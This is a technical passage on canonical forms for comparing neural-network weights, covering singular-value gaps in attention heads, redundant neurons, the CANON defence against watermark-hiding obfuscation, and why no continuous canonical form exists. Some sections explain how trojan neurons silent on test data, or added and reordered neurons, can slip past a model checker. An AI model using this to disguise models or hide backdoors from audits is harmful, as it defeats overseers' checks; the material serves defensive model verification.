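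Dropping the small singular values may discard the very changes that a checker is looking for. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, fine-tuned the language model BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. Much of the change from fine-tuning may therefore lie in the directions that the standard form represents least reliably. They removed the values from all weight matrices except the embeddings, so the result does not show how much the attention heads contributed.

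### Gaps in trained networks

How often these failures occur depends on the gaps between the singular values of trained weights, but the available evidence mostly concerns which directions look random. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared each direction in trained image classifiers with a random unit vector of length m, whose entries are approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√m. For most directions, the test could not distinguish the entries from this distribution. The exceptions belonged to the largest singular values. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, reported that 14.3% of the directions in the first hidden layer of another classifier were such exceptions.

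Staats and colleagues (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices. Some singular values of the query, key and value matrices were well above the law's range, and the corresponding directions overlapped strongly with the main directions of the layer's inputs. The attention-output matrices stayed close to the random pattern. Each matrix contains all of a layer's heads side by side, so its singular values do not show the gaps between the singular values of a single head.

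How easily a singular direction turns depends on the gaps between its singular value and the neighboring ones, not on whether the direction looks random. Even a random matrix has definite singular directions. But the random part of the spectrum has many singular values in a narrow range, while large values outside that range tend to be further apart. The directions that appear to carry learned information should therefore be more stable.

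Thamm and colleagues also measured the gaps themselves. They rescaled the singular values so that the average gap was 1 and compared the gaps s with the Wigner surmise,

P(s) = (πs/2)·e^(−πs²/4),

a formula for the gaps in random matrices. In none of the 22 layers they tested, which included layers of the large image classifiers AlexNet and VGG, could they reject this distribution. According to the formula, only about 0.8% of the gaps are less than a tenth of the average. If the singular values were independent draws, as the calculation for neuron keys assumed, it would be 9.5%. Singular values thus avoid each other to some extent, which makes extremely small gaps much rarer than near-ties among neurons.

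No one appears to have published measurements of the gaps between singular values in individual attention heads of trained models. The closest evidence is in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026), which studies the query-key product of single heads. Franco and colleagues trained a small model with one head to attend to 20 pairs of features, where a feature is a direction that represents a concept. The target attention strength fell in equal steps from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last. After training, each feature lined up with one singular direction, and the singular values followed the target strengths. If real heads behave like this, a head that attends equally strongly to two pairs of features will have two nearly equal singular values. Franco and colleagues also found indirect signs of the same alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia.

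At the start of training, a head with d = 4,096, d_k = 128 and independent, normally distributed weights has singular values of M within about 25% of their average, so the average gap between neighboring values is about 0.4% of that average. Adding random noise of 1% of the weights' standard deviation to W_Q and W_K turns a typical direction by about 4 degrees. Noise of 10% turns it by tens of degrees, which makes the individual directions useless for comparison. Storing weights in 8 bits typically causes errors of roughly 1% of their standard deviation, and storing them in 4 bits causes errors of more than 10%. Training should pull some singular values away from the rest, so the top directions of a trained head are probably more stable than this, but it is unclear how many.

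### Comparing groups of directions

Close singular values have unstable individual directions, but the subspace that these directions span together can be stable. The checker can therefore treat them as one group:

1. Choose a threshold τ. If the disturbance has size at most D, and the top group may move by at most t in Wedin's bound, τ = 2D/t is enough, provided t is below about 0.58.
2. Go down the sorted list of singular values and start a new group after σᵢ whenever σᵢ − σᵢ₊₁ is greater than τ.
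3. For each group C, compute the projection matrices U_CU_Cᵀ and V_CV_Cᵀ, and the block U_CΣ_CV_Cᵀ.
4. Compare these matrices between the two models, group by group.

Rotating the directions within a subspace or flipping their signs changes U_C but not the projection matrix U_CU_Cᵀ, since (U_CQ)(U_CQ)ᵀ = U_CQQᵀU_Cᵀ = U_CU_Cᵀ. Besides comparing projection matrices, *Spectral Methods for Data Science* lists two other ways to compare subspaces. One rotates U_C to match its counterpart U′_C in the other model as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. The other uses the principal angles, whose cosines are the singular values of U_CᵀU′_C. The book shows that all three measures agree up to a factor of √2. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares attention heads by the subspaces of their weights.

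With D = 0.001 and t = 0.1, the threshold is 0.02. In the 2 × 2 example with e = d = 0.001, both singular values belong to one group before and after the disturbance, so the projection matrix is the identity both times and does not change. The block is M itself, which changes by 0.0014.

The block is necessary because the two projection matrices do not determine which query direction goes with which key direction. For example, 25 times the identity and 25 times a quarter turn have the same singular values and projections, but as query-key products they give different attention scores. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) makes the related point that Wedin's theorem bounds the change in the projections but not in the low-rank matrix built from them.

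The bound from Wedin's theorem now depends on the gaps between groups, not the gaps within them. For a group in the middle of the list, U_CU_Cᵀ is the projection onto all directions down to the end of the group minus the projection onto all directions above the group, so it changes by at most the sum of the changes in those two projections.

Grouping is less useful when many neighbouring gaps are small. In a list such as 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, every gap is below 0.02, so all the values end up in one group, although the first and last may be far apart. The block is then the whole product M, so using the SVD has no advantage over comparing M directly.

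A checker who wants weight matrices from each model, not just blocks to compare, also has to choose one rotation within every group. *Laplacian Canonization* does this by ranking the coordinate axes by their angle to the subspace and building the new directions from them in that order. This choice is stable when the angles clearly differ, but a small disturbance can swap two axes with nearly equal angles, just as it can swap two neurons with nearly equal sort keys.

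The cutting rule has the same weakness. Suppose a diagonal matrix has the entries 1.0199 and 1, and the threshold is 0.02. The gap is 0.0199, so the rule puts both directions in one group. If the first entry rises to 1.0201, the gap exceeds the threshold and the rule splits the group in two. Neither direction has changed, but the first group's projection matrix has gone from the identity to a projection onto a single direction, a distance of 1.

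By Weyl's inequality, each singular value can move by at most D, so a gap can change by at most 2D. The cuts are certain to stay in place only if no gap lies within 2D of τ. This condition is hard to meet in a head with 128 singular values. Suppose the average gap is 0.004, the gaps follow the Wigner surmise, D is 0.0001 and τ is 0.002. Then about 8 of the 127 gaps lie within 0.0002 of τ. A typical disturbance will not push most of them across τ, but a single crossing changes the groups. Raising τ puts other gaps at risk instead and makes the groups larger.

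The same problem arises in *Untangling the SVD's of Random Matrix Sample Paths*, which tries to follow singular directions through a sequence of matrices. If two singular values differ by less than a set threshold, its method gives a warning, attempts a match anyway and puts the matrix on a blacklist. A checker could similarly mark gaps near τ as undecided.

A checker that has both models can avoid mismatched groups by using the same cuts for both, for example cutting only where the gap exceeds τ in each model. The groups then always have the same sizes in both models. A tiny disturbance can still change the measured distance abruptly, because when a gap is near τ, the checker can switch between comparing two directions separately and comparing them together. The cuts also depend on the pair of models, so the checker cannot compute them once per model and store them.

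## Dead, duplicate and cancelling neurons

Near-equal sort keys and singular values make a canonical form unstable even when every neuron is necessary. When a network has more neurons than its function requires, many different weights compute the same function without being reordered or rescaled copies of each other. A rule that only normalizes and sorts gives these weights different canonical forms.

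### Four conditions for a redundant neuron

Consider a network with one input x, one output and a layer of tanh neurons:

f(x) = d + v₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂) + …

Neuron i has the incoming weight wᵢ, the bias bᵢ and the outgoing weight vᵢ, and d is the output bias. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, calls the weights reducible if they meet at least one of these conditions:

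1. A neuron has outgoing weight zero, so it contributes nothing.
2. A neuron has incoming weight zero, so its output is the constant tanh(b), and the output bias can absorb its contribution.
3. Two neurons have the same incoming weight and the same bias. One neuron with the sum of their outgoing weights can replace both.
4. Two neurons have opposite incoming weights and opposite biases. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one neuron with the difference of their outgoing weights can replace both.

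Duplicate neurons can also cancel as a group. If their outgoing weights add up to zero, merging them leaves one neuron with outgoing weight zero, which meets condition 1.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer computes the same function as some smaller network if and only if at least one of these conditions holds. Farrugia-Roberts points out that dead, constant and proportional neurons can occur in any feedforward layer, and that only condition 4 depends on tanh.

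For relu the list is not complete. Two relu neurons are already duplicates if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's, which normalizing reveals. But relu networks can also be redundant without containing any duplicates. Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, the sum

relu(x) − relu(−x) − relu(x + 1) + relu(−x − 1)

equals x − (x + 1) = −1 for every x. None of the four neurons is constant and no two are proportional, yet a change of −1 in the output bias could replace all of them.

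### Weights that can vary freely

The three networks in the table all compute 3·tanh(2x + 1). Each neuron appears as (incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight).

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 2) | (5, 4, 0) | 0 |
| Q | (−2, −1, 1) | (2, 1, 4) | (0, 1, 2) | −1.523 |
| R | (2, 1, 3) | (1, −1, 4) | (1, −1, −4) | 0 |

In P, the first two neurons are duplicates and the third is dead. In Q, the first two have opposite weights, and the third adds the constant 2·tanh(1) = 1.523, which the output bias removes. In R, the last two neurons cancel.

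An older canonical form by Rüger and Ossen (1997) flips each neuron's signs where needed to make its bias positive, then sorts the neurons by bias. This leaves P unchanged, with two neurons tied at bias 1. In Q and R, all three neurons tie. Breaking the ties would not make the three networks' forms match, because they contain different parameter values. For example, Q still has an outgoing weight of −1 after the flip, while P has no negative weights.

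The weights can also vary continuously without changing the function. If P's first two outgoing weights are t and 3 − t, t can take any value. Changing t from 1 to 1,000 moves the weights by about 1,400, and sorting does not bring the two sets of weights closer together. The incoming weight and bias of P's third neuron can also take any values.

Normalizing a ReLU network has the same problem. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, dividing its incoming weights by their length fixes their scale but leaves their direction arbitrary. Choosing the scale that makes the weights as small as possible doesn't work either, because no such scale exists for this neuron.

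The equivalent weight settings of an irreducible tanh network are isolated points. With three neurons there are 3!·2³ = 48 of them, one for each order and choice of signs. Farrugia-Roberts proves that the equivalent settings of a reducible network instead form one connected set, where a path of straight segments connects any two settings without changing the function.

The path works because a dead neuron can take over from a live one. The dead neuron's incoming weight and bias first move to the live neuron's values, which doesn't change the network's output because the dead neuron's outgoing weight is zero. The outgoing weight then moves gradually from the live neuron to the dead one, leaving the formerly live neuron dead. Three such moves swap two live neurons without a jump. If at least half of the hidden neurons are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two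 equivalent settings. Every point on these paths is also an equivalent setting, so a checker cannot list all the equivalent settings of a reducible network, though it could in principle list the 48 settings above.

### Dead for every input, or silent on the data tried

A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero is dead for every input, which is clear from the weights alone. A ReLU neuron is also dead if its weighted input plus bias is never positive. If the inputs can take any value, this happens only when all its incoming weights are zero and its bias is zero or negative, because otherwise some input makes the sum positive.

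Inputs usually have limits, though. If they are pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest possible sum is the bias plus all the positive incoming weights. For weights (3, −2) and bias −4, this is −1, so the neuron is dead for every image, although the input (2, 0) would give a sum of 2. Inputs to later layers are often outputs of relu neurons, which are never negative, so a neuron that receives only such inputs is dead if its bias and incoming weights are all zero or negative.

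Running the network on sample data gives weaker evidence that a neuron is dead. A neuron that is active on one input in 1,000 has an 88% chance of staying silent on 128 random inputs. If a neuron stays silent on 3,000 random inputs, a checker can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about one input in 1,000, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. A trojan's trigger does not occur in ordinary data, so a neuron that responds to it may be silent in every test. If a canonical form removed all neurons that were silent in testing, a model with a trojan and one without it could end up with the same form, although their functions differ.

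Duplicates raise the same difficulty. In MNIST, some pixels near the border are black in every training image. Two neurons that differ only in their weights for these pixels give identical outputs on all the training data, but not on an image with a bright border.

### A canonical form for reducible tanh networks

The algorithm by Farrugia-Roberts first removes the redundancy and then does what the older rule did. It has three stages:

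1. Reduce. Repeat the following steps until none applies, ignoring neurons that are already blank (with all weights set to zero):
   - If a neuron has outgoing weight zero, set its incoming weight and bias to zero as well.
   - If a neuron has incoming weight zero, add v·tanh(b) to the output bias and make the neuron blank.
   - If neurons i and j have the same incoming weight and bias, add vᵢ to vⱼ and make neuron i blank.
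   - If neurons i and j have opposite incoming weights and biases, subtract vᵢ from vⱼ and make neuron i blank.
2. Fix the signs. If a remaining neuron has a negative incoming weight, flip the signs of its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight.
3. Sort. Put the neurons in order of decreasing incoming weight, and break ties by decreasing bias. The blank neurons come last, because all the others now have positive incoming weights.

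In network P, the first stage makes neuron 3 blank and merges neurons 1 and 2 into (2, 1, 3). In Q, it moves the constant 1.523 into the output bias, which becomes 0. It then subtracts neuron 1's outgoing weight from neuron 2's, which gives (2, 1, 3). Merging them the other way round gives (−2, −1, −3), which the second stage turns into (2, 1, 3). In R, merging the last two neurons gives outgoing weight 4 − 4 = 0, so the first step makes the merged neuron blank. All three networks end up with one neuron (2, 1, 3), two blank neurons and output bias 0.

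After the first stage, the remaining neurons meet none of the four conditions. The proof then uses Sussmann's theorem, which implies that two such sets of neurons that compute the same function have the same size and differ only in order and signs. The second and third stages fix the order and signs. Two live neurons cannot tie in the sort, because the first stage merged any with the same incoming weight and bias.

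The algorithm picks one representative from the set of all weight settings that compute the same function. This set can contain infinitely many orbits, and the earlier canonical forms pick a separate representative from each one. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the algorithm gives two networks the same canonical form if and only if they compute the same function.

Farrugia-Roberts extends the algorithm to any number of inputs and outputs. The sign of a neuron is then the sign of its first nonzero incoming weight, and the third stage sorts the neurons by their incoming weights in lexicographic order.

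Networks with several hidden layers are harder, because redundancy in one layer can hide redundancy in another. Suppose two duplicate neurons feed neurons p and q in the next layer, with weights (1, 2) into p and (2, 1) into q. Both p and q receive three times the duplicates' output, but their weights match only after the checker merges the duplicates, which gives each a single weight of 3. In the other direction, a neuron that feeds only dead neurons is also dead, but its outgoing weights become zero only when the checker removes those neurons. A checker would therefore have to repeat the reduction over all layers until nothing changes. Even this might miss some redundancies, because Farrugia-Roberts notes that nobody has yet catalogued those that arise between layers.

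The algorithm also requires exact equality. If rounding or fine-tuning changes the outgoing weight of P's third neuron from 0 to 0.0001, the neuron is no longer dead. It has the largest incoming weight, so it moves to the front, and the canonical form changes by 6.4.

### How hard it is to find nearly redundant neurons

A checker who expects disturbances could instead look for a reducible setting close to the given weights. Suppose every weight and bias may change by up to ε. To decide whether any reducible setting lies within that range, the checker looks for a neuron whose incoming or outgoing weight is at most ε in size, or a pair of neurons whose incoming weights and biases each differ by at most 2ε, either directly or after flipping the signs of one neuron. For 4,096 neurons there are about 8.4 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

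Finding out how many neurons are redundant at once is much harder. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, calls the smallest number of hidden neurons that can compute a network's function its rank, which is not the rank of a matrix. The paper then asks the following question:

*Given a tanh network with h hidden neurons, a distance ε > 0 and a number r, is there a weight setting of rank at most r in which every weight and bias differs from the given one by at most ε?*

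Farrugia-Roberts proves that this problem is NP-complete. A "yes" answer can be checked quickly given a suitable grouping of the neurons, and every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in a similar way can be translated into this one. No known method solves all cases in time that grows only as a power of h, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Computing the lowest rank within distance ε is at least as hard.

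The hard part is grouping the neurons. Each neuron's incoming weight and bias give a point in the plane. A group of neurons can merge after changes of at most ε if one square with side 2ε covers all their points, so the problem is to decide whether r squares can cover all h points. The proof arranges points so that a small enough cover exists exactly when a given logical formula can be true. In a network without biases, the points lie on a line and are easy to cover, but the problem remains NP-complete because it is still hard to find groups whose outgoing weights nearly cancel. This is related to the subset-sum problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

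A faster method gives an upper limit on the lowest rank. It drops neurons with an incoming weight of at most ε and gives each remaining neuron a positive incoming weight. It then goes through these neurons in order, adding each to an existing group if its weight and bias are within ε of those of the group's first member, and starting a new group otherwise. The upper limit is the number of groups whose total outgoing weight is larger than ε times the number of neurons in the group.

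The grouping of near-duplicate neurons can depend on their order. Suppose three neurons have equal biases, outgoing weight 1 and incoming weights of 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, and ε is 0.1. If the neuron with weight 1.00 comes first, the one with 1.16 is more than ε away from it and starts a second group. If the neuron with weight 1.08 comes first, both others join it and there is only one group. Reordered copies of a network can therefore get different results. Sorting the neurons first would prevent this for exact copies, but in perturbed copies, small weight changes could still reverse the order of nearly tied neurons.

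Even when computed exactly, the lowest rank near a network can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts gives an example, here with each parameter allowed to change by at most ε = 0.1. Write a neuron as (incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight). Two networks both compute 0.2·tanh(0.2x) with a neuron (0.2, 0, 0.2) and a dead neuron, which is (0, 0, 0) in the first network and (0.5, 0, 0) in the second. In the first network, the neurons can change to (0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), which cancel, so the lowest rank nearby is 0. In the second, the incoming weights can get no closer than 0.3 and 0.4, so the neurons cannot cancel and the lowest rank is 1. Two irreducible networks that compute the same function always have the same lowest rank nearby.

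The theorem is about the worst case. Farrugia-Roberts compares the problem to k-means clustering, which is also hard in theory, though a simple method often works well. The faster method is still useful, because if it counts fewer groups than there are neurons, a reducible setting is certain to be nearby. How often trained networks come close to such settings is an open question. Farrugia-Roberts cites Casper and colleagues (2021), who found many neurons with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove them with little effect on performance.

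### CANON, a defence for convolutional networks

The most direct test of removing redundancy from disguised models is CANON, a system that Jiang, Yu and colleagues described in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (March 2026). It counters a disguise in which someone adds redundant neurons to a model and reorders and rescales the rest. The model works as before, but a program that reads an ownership mark at fixed positions in the weights no longer finds it. CANON works on convolutional networks, where the output of a filter is called a channel.

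CANON goes through the layers from input to output and treats each one as follows:

1. Run the network on a fixed set of test inputs, called probes. For each channel and probe, record one number, such as the average of the channel's positive outputs over the image. If batch normalization follows the layer, take the outputs after it.
2. Note for each channel on which probes it is active, and put channels with the same on-off pattern into one bucket.
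3. Within each bucket, compare the recorded numbers of two channels. Take the median of their ratios over all probes where the first channel's number is larger than a threshold ε, and require a minimum number of such probes. The channels count as proportional if the remaining relative error is below a tolerance τ in both directions. As a safeguard, their incoming weights must be proportional too.
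4. For each group of proportional channels, add up their outgoing weights, each multiplied by the channel's ratio to a chosen representative. If the sum is close to zero in every later layer that reads the group, drop all its channels. Otherwise keep the representative and give it the summed weights.
5. Rewrite all the later layers that read these channels so that they match the smaller layer.

Suppose four channels give these numbers on four probes, and one later layer with two outputs reads them.

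| Channel | Numbers on the probes | On-off pattern | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0, 1.2, 0 | 1010 | (1, 3) |
| B | 0.8, 0, 2.4, 0 | 1010 | (2, −1) |
| C | 0.5, 0, 0.3, 0 | 1010 | (0, 1) |
| D | 0, 0.7, 0, 0.1 | 0101 | (4, 2) |

A, B and C fall into one bucket. B is twice A on both active probes, but C is 1.25 times A on one and 0.25 times A on the other, so only A and B form a group. Their combined outgoing weights are (1, 3) + 2·(2, −1) = (5, 1), and CANON keeps A with these weights. If B's outgoing weights were (−0.5, −1.5), the sum would be (0, 0) and CANON would drop both channels, unless another layer also read A and B and their combined weights there were not zero.

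Step 5 rewrites later layers using a matrix M that gives the old channel outputs in terms of the new ones, y_old = M·y_new. A later layer with weights W gives the same result with weights WM, because W·y_old = WM·y_new. CANON has to rewrite every layer that takes these channels as input, not only the next one, or the others would get the wrong inputs. Where a residual connection adds two branches, CANON gives both the same channel layout. Where a network concatenates the channels of several branches, CANON combines the branches' matrices into one block-diagonal matrix.

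Jiang and colleagues do not state the values they used for ε, τ or the threshold below which a sum of outgoing weights counts as zero, so another group would have to choose its own to reproduce the system.

### Recovery with and without the clean model

Jiang and colleagues tested nine ownership-mark schemes. Five read the mark from weights, two from activations, and two from special modules that need a secret key. They embedded each mark in four image classifiers trained on MNIST (ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet). They then applied five variants of the disguise, which added channels to every layer they could change. The added channels equalled 20% of the layer's width in the main test and 50% in another. Each scheme's score is 1 if the program reads the whole mark correctly and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

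The final check compares the recovered model with the clean one from before the disguise. For each pair of filters, one from each model, it calculates the relative error

‖w_recovered − w_clean‖ / ‖w_clean‖,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It then repeatedly matches the two unmatched filters with the smallest error. The model passes if the largest error among the matched pairs is below a tolerance. This check allows for a different order of filters and, when enabled, a different positive scale for each filter.

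All 180 combinations of scheme, network and variant passed at both 20% and 50%, which Jiang and colleagues describe as 100% recovery. For ResNet-18 they tried seven tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, and the largest error was 0.0000 each time. The classifiers' accuracy did not change. The check covers only the layers that contain the mark, which are all 21 in ResNet-18 for one scheme but a single layer for another.

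They also calculated what the programs would read if CANON's output went to them directly, without matching it to the clean model. The table shows the lowest and highest scores at 20% added channels.

| Network | After the disguise | After CANON, matched to the clean model | After CANON alone, eight schemes | After CANON alone, RIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.41–0.61 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.36–0.61 | 0.98–0.99 |
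| EfficientNet | 0.38–0.62 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.42–0.55 | 0.90–0.92 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.39–0.61 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.33–0.59 | 0.97–0.98 |
| DenseNet | 0.41–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.39–0.59 | 0.95 |

With the clean model, every score returned to its value before the disguise. Without it, eight of the nine schemes did no better than guessing, and only RIGA, one of the schemes that read weights, still worked. CANON removes the redundant channels but does not put the rest in a standard order. In these results the order came from the clean model, so CANON is not strictly a canonical form. Sorting the channels afterward would supply an order without the clean model, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

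Another test on ResNet-18 supports this explanation. When the disguise added redundant channels but did not deliberately reorder or rescale the others, five schemes recovered their marks perfectly after CANON removed dead or cancelling channels, even without the clean model. When the added channels were duplicates, eight schemes scored at most 0.63. Jiang and colleagues explain that merging duplicates can change the order of the channels.

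A proposed weaker criterion covers cases where the strict check fails or is unavailable. It requires CANON to restore a set share of the score that the disguise removed, minus a small allowance. The checker still needs the clean model's score to calculate how much score was lost.

When models had no disguise, CANON removed no channels in any of the four networks with any of the nine marks, and the scores changed by at most 0.04. The owner of a mark wants such models left almost unchanged, but a canonical form for comparing models should also remove the redundancy that training leaves behind, and do so equally in both models.

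CANON usually took around ten seconds. Jiang and colleagues also ran ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, adding up to 100% of each layer's width in extra channels, and all of these models passed the strict check too.

All the disguised copies in these tests computed the same function as the original, apart from tiny rounding differences. Jiang and colleagues did not combine the disguise with quantization or fine-tuning, so the results give little evidence about disturbed copies. After a disturbance, two duplicates are no longer exactly proportional, and CANON's result depends on its unpublished tolerances. Its grouping can also form chains, as the grouping of close singular values can.

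CANON tests whether a channel is silent, or whether two channels are proportional, only on its probe inputs, so the result may not hold on other inputs. The extra condition on the incoming weights protects only against false duplicates, because a channel that is silent on every probe has no ratios to compute. A checker who is worried about trojans should therefore remove such a channel only if its weights prove that it is dead.

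The system does not rewrite channels across attention layers or LayerNorm, which normalizes a token's whole vector at once, because both mix channels. Transformers contain both in every block, and Jiang and colleagues did not test any transformer. The same steps could in principle work on the hidden neurons of a transformer's feedforward layer, which lie between two weight matrices with no LayerNorm or attention in between. They would not apply to the vectors that pass from block to block or to the attention heads.

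## Why no canonical form can be continuous everywhere

The failures described so far come from particular rules, such as sorting by a key or making a direction's largest entry positive, so a cleverer rule might seem able to avoid them. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, proved that no rule can do so for two kinds of symmetry transformation:

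- If the transformations reorder n points in d dimensions, no continuous canonical form exists when n and d are both larger than 1.
- If they apply one orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) to n points in d dimensions, none exists when n is larger than d.

A canonical form is continuous if its output changes as little as we like when the change to its input is small enough. Dym and colleagues show that if a canonical form is not continuous, some continuous score computed from it will jump when the original input changes slightly.

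### The integers on a line

The paper's first example is the number line with the integers acting on it by addition. The orbit of 0.3 contains 1.3, 2.3, −0.7 and so on. The orbits form a circle, because moving from 0 to 1 passes through every orbit once and ends at the orbit where it began. A canonical form picks one number from each orbit. For example, we can pick the number that is at least 0 and less than 1, which turns 1.3 into 0.3. With this rule, the output drops from 0.999 to 0 as the input rises from 0.999 to 1.

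Suppose some other rule c were continuous. For every x, c(x) differs from x by a whole number, because both lie in the same orbit. As x rises from 0 to 1, this difference varies continuously, and a continuous quantity that takes only whole-number values is constant, so c(1) = c(0) + 1. But 0 and 1 lie in the same orbit, so c(1) = c(0), which is a contradiction.

The general proof has the same structure. Let q be the map that takes each input to its orbit. A continuous canonical form gives every member of an orbit the same result, so it defines a continuous map s from orbits to inputs. That result lies in the same orbit, so q(s(o)) = o for every orbit o, which makes s a continuous right inverse of q. To show that no such s exists, Dym and colleagues look for a loop or closed surface that cannot shrink to a point in the space of orbits, but whose image under s can shrink to a point in the space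 of inputs. Applying q to each stage of that shrinking would shrink the original loop or surface too, which is a contradiction. In the example, the loop is the circle of orbits, and its image lies on a line, where any loop can shrink to a point.

### Reordering neurons

Dym and colleagues prove their theorem for point clouds, such as the atoms of a molecule. We can deduce that it also applies to a hidden layer by treating each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights.

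Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight. Neuron p has the weights (3, 2) and neuron q has (1, 2). Both neurons then move half a turn around the point (2, 2), staying on opposite sides of it. After a quarter turn, p is at (2, 3) and q is at (2, 1). After the half turn, p is at (1, 2) and q is at (3, 2), which is the original layer with its neurons swapped.

A canonical form lists the two neurons in one order or the other. The neurons always stay 2 apart, so the two possible lists are always 2.83 apart, and a continuous rule cannot switch between them. If a continuous rule lists p first at the start, it must still list p first at the end, so the first neuron in the list moves from (3, 2) to (1, 2). But the start and the end lie in one orbit, so their lists must be equal. Every rule therefore jumps by 2.83 somewhere along this path. Sorting by incoming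 weight jumps at the quarter turn, where both incoming weights equal 2. Any other continuous sort key also ties somewhere, because the difference between the two neurons' keys changes sign during the half turn.

A better rule can only move the jumps to other weights. The jumps don't require duplicate neurons, since p and q are never close to each other. The argument fails when each neuron has a single number, because two points on a line cannot swap places without meeting.

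In a ReLU network, a canonical form must also fix each neuron's scale, but the same contradiction follows because two neurons can change places without ever becoming rescaled copies of each other. Fixing the scale also adds another discontinuity. If a neuron has outgoing weight zero, all positive multiples of its nonzero incoming weights lie in one orbit and have the same nonzero canonical form. As the multiple shrinks to zero, the neuron's weights all approach zero, where the canonical form is zero.

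### Mixing the columns of an attention head

*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) describes how applying one orthogonal matrix to both the queries and keys of a head leaves all scores unchanged. The query and key matrices have d rows each, so the same matrix acts on 2d points in d_k dimensions. With d = 4,096 and d_k = 128, there are n = 8,192 points, far more than the number of dimensions, so the theorem rules out a continuous canonical form for these rotations.

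A head also allows every invertible matrix A, not just orthogonal ones. The theorem does not cover this case directly, because it assumes a compact group, whose matrices have bounded entries. A canonical form for all invertible matrices also need not be one for rotations, since its output may lie outside the smaller orbit under rotations. The impossibility still carries over whenever d_k is smaller than d, as the following deduction shows.

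Take a head with d = 2 and d_k = 1, and let W_Q and W_K both be the column (cos t, sin t). As t goes from 0° to 180°, both columns turn from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). A = −1 takes the first pair of matrices to the last, so the two pairs lie in one orbit and must have the same canonical form. A canonical form multiplies W_Q by some nonzero number a(t) and divides W_K by it. If the canonical form is continuous, a(t) is too, and since a(t) is never zero, it keeps its sign. But the canonical W_Q is (a(0°), 0) at t = 0° and (−a(180°), 0) at t = 180°. These must be equal, so a(0°) and a(180°) have opposite signs, which contradicts a(t) keeping its sign.

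For larger heads, we can rotate one column of each matrix in the same way, towards a direction perpendicular to all the other columns, and keep the other columns fixed. The same argument then applies with the determinant of A in place of a(t), since the determinant is never zero but would have to change sign. The matrices keep full rank along the whole path, and the singular values of the query-key product stay constant. A rule for heads must therefore jump even if all singular values are positive and far apart. In the example, the sign rule jumps at 135 degrees, where the entries of the column are −0.707 and 0.707.

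The argument requires a direction outside the column space of W_Q, so it does not apply to a single head with d_k = d. In that case, the rule that sets W_Q to the identity is continuous wherever W_Q is invertible.

The value and output matrices have the same freedom with any position encoding, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out, so the argument also holds for them. With rotary encoding, A can only rotate and rescale the queries and keys within each plane. The determinant argument then fails, because a half turn within the plane can gradually undo the minus sign. But Dym and colleagues' proof for rotations in two dimensions still works. It considers pairs of points in the plane whose squared distances from the origin add up to 1. These pairs form a sphere in four dimensions, and their orbits form an ordinary sphere. Any continuous map of an ordinary sphere into the larger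 one can be shrunk to a point. A continuous right inverse would therefore let the sphere of orbits shrink to a point within itself, which is impossible. Setting the two query columns of a plane equal to its two key columns produces this case inside a rotary head.

Dym and colleagues also measured the effect in a software library that learns to put three-dimensional point clouds into a standard orientation. They created pairs of clouds close to a cloud whose points all lie on one line. The standard forms of the two clouds in a pair differed by 111% of their size on average, compared with 0.0017% near a random cloud.

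### Where continuous rules exist

Sorting plain numbers is continuous. Sverdlov and colleagues note that it even preserves distances. The distance between two sorted lists equals the smallest distance between the original lists over all reorderings. In the two-neuron example, the sorted incoming weights therefore move smoothly from (3, 1) through (2, 2) and back to (3, 1), while the sorted list of neurons jumps.

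A continuous canonical form also exists under orthogonal transformations when there are at most as many points as dimensions. If the points are the columns of a matrix X, the form is the square root of XᵀX, which no rotation or reflection changes. Its columns have the same inner products as those of X, so it lies in the same orbit. An attention head has too many rows for this to work.

The theorem also allows a checker to describe an orbit continuously, as long as the description doesn't have to be a set of weights. For example, the query-key product of a head changes continuously with the weights, but no rule for factoring it into W_Q and W_K is continuous everywhere. Exactness is easier to achieve than continuity. *LexiCan* (2026) gives a canonical form for every point cloud, including symmetric ones where other rules have several answers, but it notes that lexicographic sorting, though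 exact, is discontinuous.

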